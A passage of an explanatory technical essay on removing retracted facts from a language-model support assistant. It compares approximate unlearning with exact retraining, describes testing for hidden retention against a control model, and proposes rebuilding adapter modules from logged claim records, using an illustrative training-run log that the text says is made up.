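| Correction in a module | Nothing, since the old claim stays underneath | Train the correction | Errors when the module misses a relevant question |
| Sparse memory layer | Perhaps a single fact, but untested | Restore slots, or repeat the later training | Score on other questions fell by 11% |

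The tests used different tasks, so only the 71% and the 11% are directly comparable.

### Removing a claim or hiding it

Many unlearning methods adjust the finished weights instead of retraining, until the model stops giving the unwanted answer. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* classes these methods as approximate, and SISA and full retraining as exact. An approximate method might remove the figure of 500, or it might only train the model not to say it.

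A model can contain a fact that doesn't appear in its answers, as with the newer facts in Hossain and colleagues' tests or the datasets that DebugLM's tags blocked. These weren't tests of unlearning, but they show that the export limit's absence from a model's answers is weak evidence that the figure has been removed from the weights. A differently worded question or later training could bring it back.

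A better test compares the treated model with a control that trained on the same material without the server response. The engineer asks both models for the limit and the recommended spacing, and checks the probability each gives to 500 and to other plausible limits, such as 400 and 600. If the treated model gives 500 a higher probability than the control, it still retains some of the claim. A much lower probability is also suspicious, because a model that had never learned the figure would not avoid it. The engineer should repeat the comparison after the next round of training and test unrelated questions, since changes to shared weights can do serious damage, as the 89% drop in Lin and colleagues' test shows.

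Training a control for every retraction would take as much compute as the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. The company could train controls for a sample of retractions to test whether its unlearning method works.

How much it matters that a claim is hidden rather than erased depends on why it has to go. Bourtoule and colleagues designed their standard for people who want their personal data erased, and point out that repairing the damage from corrupted data doesn't require one as strict. If a model has learned a customer's address, the company needs to erase it. A wrong export limit does no harm if the model never uses it again, which means it must also stop giving the 7.2 seconds and any other advice based on the limit.

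### Rebuilding the weights from the claim records

No method reliably finds and removes a single claim from finished weights, so the company should never depend on doing this. It can keep the full claim records in its store and treat the weights as a copy built from them. To correct a claim, the company first changes the record in the store, then rebuilds whichever part of the weights is out of date.

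For this, it needs a log of every training run. The entry for 8 March could look like this (the details are made up):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run | T-12, 8 March |
| Module | Adapter for server responses |
| Starting weights | Base model B-3 |
| Claim records | C-103 (the limit of 500) and 2,399 others, with their status on that day |
| Training text | 40 passages and questions per record, each with the record's ID |
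| Settings | Training software, order of the text, random seed |
| In use | Support assistant, from 9 March |

On 12 March, the engineer looks up the six claims from the test machine and finds that they all went into run T-12. The log already shows which text the company used, so the engineer doesn't need an influence function. The engineer then follows the derivation links to any claims based on those six and checks whether they went into other runs.

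The company next detaches the adapter and has the assistant answer from the store. The company then trains a new adapter from the base model on the records that are still accepted, and tests it with questions about the six claims and a sample of the others. It shouldn't continue training the old adapter on corrected text, because that could hide the limit of 500 without removing it.

The company also has to decide how long to wait before rebuilding. Suppose it has 20 modules and retracts 30 claims a month, each equally likely to be in any module. Rebuilding after each retraction would take 30 rebuilds, while waiting until the end of the month would take about 16, because some modules contain several of the retracted claims. Waiting saves nearly half the work, but most of the modules would be detached by the end of the month, and the assistant would depend on the store for everything in them.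 The company could rebuild immediately for claims that might cause harm, and for the others block the affected questions until the next scheduled rebuild.

This approach has other drawbacks. The company has to store every module and its training text, run a router, and accept somewhat worse answers than joint training might give. The model may also be worse at combining facts from different modules. Because training involves some randomness, each rebuild can change answers unrelated to the retraction, so the company has to retest the whole assistant.

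The design fails if the log is incomplete. Suppose the company trains a smaller model on the assistant's answers from 9 to 12 March. The smaller model could learn the limit of 500 even though its log has no record of the server response. The company would have to log those answers as training text too, with links to the model that wrote them and to the records in that model's prompt.

Privacy rules can also conflict with rebuilding. If the company has deleted a customer's chat, it can't train the next version of the module on that chat, so true claims may be lost along with the personal data. The company could keep a useful claim without the customer's details if the claim contains nothing personal.

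The base model remains outside the company's control. If its developer trained it on an old forum post that gives the export limit as 500, the company can detach every module and still get that answer. It can't search text that the developer hasn't published, and it can't afford to train the base model again. It can only put the current limit in the prompt and check that the answer agrees with the store.
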